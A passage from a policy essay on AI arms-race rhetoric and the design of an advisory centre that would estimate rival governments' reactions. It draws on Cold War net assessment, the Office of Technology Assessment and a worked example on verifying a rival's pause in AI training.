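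Both questions depend on much of the same knowledge. An offer to limit bombers in return for cuts in Soviet missiles could have drawn on the finding that Soviet leaders feared bombers. The finding that arms spending was crippling the Soviet economy suggested that Moscow might eventually want a deal, as it did under Gorbachev. RSIS similarly argues that without the office, American leaders are more likely to misjudge Chinese intentions and stumble into a conflict.

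A centre on technology races could therefore borrow Marshall's method of looking far ahead and studying how rivals think. It would also have to estimate what a rival would accept.

### Race rhetoric and AI

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race may do harm even without an inflated estimate. They distinguish the danger of a real race, in which developers cut corners on safety, from the danger of describing AI as a race when it may not be one. The description can push governments to hurry, turn foreign researchers into opponents, and make it harder to discuss how to use the technology safely. It may also bring about the race it describes. They recommend presenting AI as a shared project instead.

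*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, develops this view, though its contributors do not all agree. Verity Harding accepts that countries will compete over AI, but thinks that framing this as an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as real strategic need does, which fits the missile gap well. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, instead uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they are complacent about new technology. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also quotes Roy Austin of Howard University, who fears a race to the bottom on civil rights.

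*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including NATO, the African Union and the G20. It found that these bodies had reached similar priorities, such as accountability and data protection, by different methods, although the researchers had expected rivalry between the United States and China to divide them. This suggests that officials who watch only those two countries will miss other chances to cooperate. The finding is only weak evidence about whether the two can restrain each other, since a government can endorse accountability and still race.

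The harm is easier to see in decisions about safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies and others are using a supposed race with China to justify weaker safety standards for military AI. It contrasts this with a Cold War proposal by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr proposed an explicit limit on the risk from nuclear power, equivalent to 100 deaths a year per million people. He based it on the everyday risks that people already accept, and it did not depend on how fast the Soviet Union was building reactors.

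None of this work measures how much the rhetoric changes what governments do. If the competition between the two powers is as real as Ferguson believes, changing the vocabulary would not end it. But rhetoric can still matter when it comes from an official body with a spending proposal.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect American security. In November 2024, the commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence supplies. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission gave very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Turobov thinks Beijing measures leadership in AI mainly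 by how widely it puts the technology to use.

The recommendation closely fits the early steps of the objection. A body whose job is to watch one rival, China, proposed a very large programme on thin evidence about China's aims, and its proposal included no estimate of how China would respond. A public American commitment to race would give Chinese leaders a good reason to expect no restraint, and in an assurance game that could be enough to make them race too. There is no clear evidence that the recommendation itself changed Chinese policy.

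The historical comparison is awkward for the commission. American scientists urged Roosevelt to study an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. By 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war, but American intelligence officers did not learn this until late 1944. The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the original reason no longer applied.

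### The cost of looking away

Those scientists were right to worry given what they knew, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. Governments have also badly underestimated rivals. Weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Western governments also missed the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme for years.

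Warnings can be useful without starting a race. In 2016, the office under Marshall's successor studied a prolonged war with China or Russia and found that the United States had too few munitions and could not quickly make more. Krepinevich argues that acting on the finding would have left the United States much better prepared for Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Larger stocks might have alarmed Russia, but they would also have made attacking a neighbour less attractive.

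Closer study can also calm fears. In the mid-1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than the United States. According to the National Review, Marshall saw at RAND that analysts were impressed by the number of Soviet bombers and had overlooked their weaknesses. From 1956, spy planes photographed Soviet airfields, and the pictures showed far fewer bombers than expected. Dispelling fears of a bomber gap, and of a missile gap, required studying the Soviet Union.

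The objection is therefore strongest against bodies that benefit from alarm or answer only to people who do, and weaker against studying a race in general. A government without its own analysts would still hear about the rival, but mostly from armed services and companies seeking funding or contracts.

### Which safeguards might work?

Published track records would help expose a body that always overestimates. Marshall's office had almost none, and the BDM study appeared nearly twenty years after Team B. A centre could release its main forecasts after about five years, with sensitive details removed. Immediate publication could be a mistake, since disclosure raises the risk in some models of races. But an ordinary track record would make analysts look good even if their warnings had provoked the rival, as with the 300 missiles. Analysts should therefore record two forecasts of what the rival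 will do, one if their own government builds more and one if it does not. Only one can be tested, but reviewers could at least see whether the analysts had expected a reaction.

Competing teams of analysts work badly if they all share the same bias. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised the Team B exercise because the outsiders on Pipes's panel represented only a hard-line view. Suppose a rival country has 100 missiles, and an agency's estimates are equally likely to be 80 or 120. A hawkish team that corrects only the low estimates will raise the average from 100 to 110, even though every correction is accurate. To offset this bias, a second team would need to look just as hard for signs that the rival is weaker or more cautious than it seems.

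The most useful safeguard is probably a duty to estimate how the other side will react. The United States tried something similar in 1975, when Congress began requiring "arms control impact statements" with funding requests for major weapons. The departments that wanted the weapons supplied the drafts, and the first statements were so thin that congressional committees complained. Later ones were longer but seem to have changed few decisions. Someone other than the buyer should write such an estimate, and the minister should have to read it before approving the money. The B-1 analysis shows that a small staff can predict a rival's reaction well enough to influence a large purchase.

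## What would a centre need to give useful advice?

An estimate of how a rival will react is no use if the minister does not read or believe it. Some advisory bodies have done good work and still lost their funding. Research on science advice helps explain why, and suggests what a centre would need.

### Relevant, credible and legitimate

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) studied how scientific information reaches people who make decisions about water, fishing, farming and the weather. It concluded that these people use advice only if they find it relevant, credible and legitimate. Relevant advice bears on a choice they face and arrives in time. Credible advice meets their standards of evidence. Legitimate advice comes from a process they think is fair and has considered their interests.

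Advice that does badly on any one of these usually fails, even if it does well on the others. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, because it did not answer the questions they were asking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care to be credible, but participants from poorer countries began to question its early work because so few of their scientists were involved.

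Strengthening one quality can weaken another. If a minister helps to choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but critics may suspect that the minister also influenced the findings. Analysts who keep their distance look more objective but may spend a year on a question nobody needs answered. Inviting Chinese experts could make an American study of the AI race fairer and more accurate, but some members of Congress would trust it less.

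Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing the three qualities, but the qualities do not always conflict. In south-western Nebraska, farmers, officials and scientists worked together on a model of a shrinking underground water supply. The farmers' questions made the model relevant, and local measurements made it more believable to the farmers.

Researchers have since used this test in other fields. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health advice, and Oliver and Pearce's *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?* applies it to policymaking in general. An arms race is a harder case because much of the evidence is secret. Most readers can't check the analysis, so they will judge it by who its authors are and whether they were right before.

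### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that Congress would not have to rely on government departments for technical advice about their own proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the OTA produced about 750 reports and shorter papers over more than two decades. In its last ten years the office was allowed up to 143 permanent staff, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

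Twelve members of Congress sat on the office's board, three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed a director for up to six years. Committee chairs could request studies, including on behalf of their committee's most senior opposition member. The board could also request them, as could the director after consulting the board. Departments had to give the office any information it asked for. Its reports compared policy options but did not recommend one.

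*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, lists 15 stages in writing one of the office's full reports. Staff consulted the committees, obtained the board's approval and recruited a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, including people from industry, trade unions and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times, and up to 100 other outsiders commented on the draft. The director and the board then had to approve it. A report took one to two years and cost about $500,000. This procedure helped make the reports credible, but some came out after Congress had made its decision.

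The office used a quicker process for its first study of missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles. The office hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, to write a background paper, and two senators asked to have it in time for a hearing. The paper, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984), concluded that the chance of a successful defence using beam weapons was too remote to guide national policy.

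Background papers did not need the board's approval, and this one cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Board members received it the day before a senator released it. An Army official had warned that the draft contained sensitive material from other offices, but nobody obtained formal security clearance for the paper. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw it because of "numerous errors". The director asked three experts to review the paper, and they advised against withdrawing it. Warner objected that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence.

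The paper was highly relevant because the senators had it in time for their hearing. But skipping the usual steps made it easy for supporters of missile defence to call it biased, whether or not its physics was right.

The Office of Technology Assessment then used its full procedure, and in 1985 it published a long report on missile defence and a companion report on anti-satellite weapons and arms control. In the main report, the office doubted that any system could protect the whole population if the Soviet Union was determined to defeat it. Its third study, *SDI* (1988), examined the software and found a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. The longer procedure did not win over the critics. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, who later pushed to merge ACDA into the State Department, called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

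Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and ended the office's funding the next year. Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible, praised its staff but said other agencies could do the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service failed. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law, but it has had no money since early 1996.

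The missile defence studies probably contributed to the office's reputation for bias, although Packard's main argument was duplication. The bipartisan board did not save the office, because equal seats give little protection if one party gets most of the benefit. Democrats had controlled the House throughout the office's life, so they chaired the House committees that could ask for studies. One Republican, Marjorie Holt, left the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office.

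Giving the director more independence would not have been an easy solution. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article, describes how the second director, Russell Peterson, drew up the office's own list of priorities. This suited the office's original purpose of giving early warnings, but committees complained that it was neglecting their needs.

### Six design choices

A centre's advice should go to a named person or committee, such as the head of government or a minister, who has to read it before making a decision. A powerful reader makes the work relevant, but a centre that depends on one patron may not outlast that person. Boyd and Wilson's *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021) mentions a series of New Zealand reports on risk that stopped when the chief science adviser left and the government changed. The law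 could require the head of government to reply to the advice in writing within 30 days, with a copy to a small committee from all the main parties. This duty should cover only a few large decisions a year, such as a pause in AI training or a major export control, so that it doesn't become a formality.

Analysts also need access to secret government information and to company information. The OTA's legal right to information from government departments is a good model. To reassure companies, analysts could read sensitive material at a company's offices and take away only their conclusions. Anything the analysts publish would need a security review first. The OTA and the Pentagon began drafting a standard procedure for this after the dispute over Carter's paper. The centre's procedure should include a deadline, so that a department cannot block a report by never replying.

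Complete secrecy would protect negotiators but could also hide poor work, as it may have done at the Office of Net Assessment. A centre could keep its current advice secret but publish its methods and old forecasts. In either case, the minister should not be able to change its conclusions.

The staff should include AI engineers, inspection specialists, diplomats and people who know the rival's language and politics. The 2024 talks in Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese diplomats, show the risk of each side bringing only some of these skills. Officials on loan from ministries would know what ministers need, but they might avoid offending the ministry they will return to, so most of the staff should be permanent. About 30 people might be enough, since the Office of Net Assessment had about a dozen. At the OTA's 1995 cost per permanent employee, 30 people would cost around $7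 million a year in 2019 prices, though AI engineers and secure offices would probably raise that.

Contact with experts in rival states is the riskiest choice for security, but without it analysts may badly misread the other side. The centre could send staff without access to secrets to meet these experts and report to colleagues who have access. Those colleagues could suggest questions, though even a question can reveal what a government is worried about. The centre could instead pay an outside institute to hold the meetings, which is safer but slower.

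Finally, the centre needs secure funding. The OTA's fate shows that a law offers little protection without a budget. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that politicians will close a centre each time they vote on its money. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 36 percent with annual votes and 81 percent with a vote every five years. A new majority can usually cancel a longer grant, but it has to do so deliberately. A long grant would also protect a centre that had become useless, so it should come with an outside review.

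### Where to put it

Boyd and Wilson compared eight options for where to place a New Zealand body on extreme risks, such as pandemics and nuclear winter. They judged each option, without numerical scores, on seven features, including whether the body would be apolitical, transparent and able to coordinate the whole government. They preferred a commissioner who reports to parliament and works with a parliamentary committee. They accepted that a government could ignore this commissioner, as New Zealand governments sometimes seem to ignore the commissioner for the environment.

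The table draws on their comparison and on the cases described earlier.

| Host | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | Quick access to the person who decides | A new leader can close it or dictate its conclusions |
| Foreign ministry | Knows the rival and conducts the talks | May put good relations ahead of unwelcome findings |
| Defence ministry | Has secret intelligence and military expertise | Has an interest in its own weapons |
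| Parliament | Independent of ministers, with members from several parties | May lack secrets and hear about decisions too late |
| AI institute | Understands the technology and has contacts in companies | Knows little about rival governments, and companies may become less open |
| Outside institute | Can speak freely and meet rival experts | Ministers can ignore it |
| International body | Can bring rivals together | Has no national secrets, and a powerful member may obstruct it |

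A parliamentary commissioner seems less suitable for arms races than for most other extreme risks. A government may have to answer a rival's offer within days, and its answer may depend on secret intelligence. Boyd and Wilson also want such a body to be completely transparent, which suits a plan for surviving a volcanic winter better than an estimate of what a rival would accept.

An international host would be fairer to all sides but probably slow to set up. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) suggests that a single global institution for AI could prevent contradictory policies, as happened when the treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that warm the climate. It would also spare smaller countries the cost of attending many separate meetings. But large negotiations take time. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months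 to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. A badly designed global body could also be hard to reform and might hinder the creation of a better one.

These warnings mostly concern bodies that make rules. An advisory centre could start with far fewer members. Several countries could also set up their own centres and agree on common terms and methods. Cihon and colleagues note that separate trade agreements did come together in the World Trade Organization, although this took decades.

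For a country like the United States or Britain, the best choice is probably a small office created by law, outside the ministries, that advises the head of government and has a board drawn from all the main parties. An outside institute could run most of the meetings with rival experts. No government seems to have tried this combination, so the case for it rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

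### An example: should we match a rival's pause?

Suppose a rival government announces that its companies will stop training new frontier models for six months and invites other countries to do the same. A minister asks the centre whether to match the pause and wants an answer in ten days.

The analysts would first find out what the rival has stopped. The pause might barely slow progress if research continued, as it did during Anthropic's delay, or if the rival had just finished a large training run. They would also check how far ahead their own country's companies are, whether the minister has the legal power to stop them, and how the rival would interpret a refusal.

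They would then ask whether they could detect cheating. The prospects are fairly good at data centres that the rival has declared, if the rival accepts power meters there. When thousands of chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator claims only to be serving customers. Over a long run, the method caught most disguised training within a day.

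Secret data centres are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips use about 130 megawatts, and that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Chips four years newer could therefore do the same work with about 20 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so a 20-megawatt site might not stand out.

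Baker and colleagues say that training spread across several small sites is also becoming more practical. They suggest looking at the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment. Secure chips would not solve the problem because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, they provide no information about data centres that do not use them.

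The analysts can combine this evidence to estimate how likely the rival is to comply. Suppose they start with an estimate of 50 percent and then ask the rival to accept meters at its 30 largest declared sites.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the rival complies | Chance of seeing it if the rival cheats | New estimate that the rival will comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival accepts the meters | 60% | 30% | 67% |
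| No unexplained alarm in 30 days | 100% | 45% | 82% |

The 45 percent figure assumes that half of cheats would train at a declared site, where the meters miss 10 percent of them, and half at a secret site, where intelligence misses 80 percent in the first month. If all cheats used secret sites, a month with no detections would raise the estimate only to 71 percent.

In the assurance game described earlier, holding back was the better choice for a country more than 50 percent confident that its rival would do the same, or more than 80 percent confident if being left behind would be a disaster. Losing one month is unlikely to be a disaster for a country with a lead of six months or more, but losing six months might be. An estimate of 67 percent therefore supports a 30-day pause but not yet a six-month one.

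| Option | When to choose it | When to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training | The rival refuses all checks, or its pause stops very little | The rival accepts meters |
| Pause for 30 days, then review | The estimate is above 50 percent and the lead is at least six months | The rival cannot explain an alarm within five days, or two independent sources report secret training |
| Pause for six months | The estimate is above 80 percent | For the same reasons, or if a developer in a third country nearly catches up |

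On these numbers, the centre would advise the minister to offer a 30-day pause, starting when the meters are working. An alarm alone should not end the pause, because if each of the 30 sites has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm during the month, there is a 26 percent chance of at least one.

The government should also tell the rival in advance how it would respond to an alarm. Mengesha recommends that organisations share both their warning signs and the reasoning that would lead from a warning to an action. If the rival knows it has five days to explain an alarm, it has a reason to answer quickly and is less likely to be surprised if training resumes.

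The analysts should admit that most of these percentages are judgments. If they had started at 30 percent instead of 50, the rival's acceptance of meters would have raised the estimate only to 46 percent, and they would have advised against a pause. They do not know how many secret data centres the rival has, whether its leaders would keep their promise if doing so began to hurt their interests, or how much safer a pause would make AI. They also have to ask whether the minister would rather race alone than have both sides pause. If so, the minister faces a prisoner's dilemma, and the 50 percent threshold does not apply.

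### Would governments listen, and could existing bodies do the work?

Governments that want to win may ignore advice to hold back. Nixon and Kissinger ignored ACDA's warning about missiles with several warheads, and Carter's paper did not stop the Strategic Defense Initiative. A centre would probably have more influence on an undecided leader, as ACDA did in 1993, than on one determined to race.

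Even a competitive leader needs to know how a rival will respond and whether an apparent concession is a trick. The centre should therefore be willing to recommend racing when the evidence supports it. If it always recommended restraint, ministers could predict its advice and would have little reason to read it.

The OTA was closed partly because of the argument that existing bodies could do its work more cheaply. Congress later asked one of them, now called the Government Accountability Office, to take on technology assessment. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the OTA had completed 15 to 20 full reports a year. The comparison is rough because the reports may have differed in size, but it suggests that work does not move to another body just because that body could do it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set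 up a dedicated office for technology assessment, with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

An existing body could therefore do the job if it had the staff, access and a clear instruction to study races. A government that doubts the need for a new centre could assign this task to a team of six for two years, in an office that already handles secret intelligence. The government would learn at small cost whether ministers used the team's advice, and could make the team a permanent centre if they did.

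### How to tell if it is failing

The disasters the centre is meant to help prevent are too rare to judge it by, so reviewers need measures that could show within a few years whether it is failing.

A review of the centre could start with whether its advice arrives in time and whether officials use it. The centre is failing if more than a quarter of its advice arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. If 20 pieces of advice in a row change nothing in officials' plans, not even the details, either the advice is poor or the government does not want it.

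Forecasts are the easiest part to score. Reviewers can square the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not), then average the results. Lower scores are better. Ten forecasts of 80 percent, of which eight come true, score 0.16, while always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. A centre's forecasts add nothing if they cannot beat 0.25. Outsiders should choose the questions, because analysts could otherwise get a good score by predicting the obvious.

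Reviewers should also check whether the errors mostly go in one direction, which would suggest bias. An unbiased centre would have only about a 1 percent chance of overestimating a rival's forces in nine or more of ten independent forecasts. Reviewers should also check whether the opposition still asks for studies and whether experts from rival states still come to meetings. A fall in either would be an early sign that people no longer think the centre is fair.

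The government should set these limits before the centre opens and appoint reviewers from outside the centre. If the centre misses most of them after five years, the government should replace its leaders or close it.
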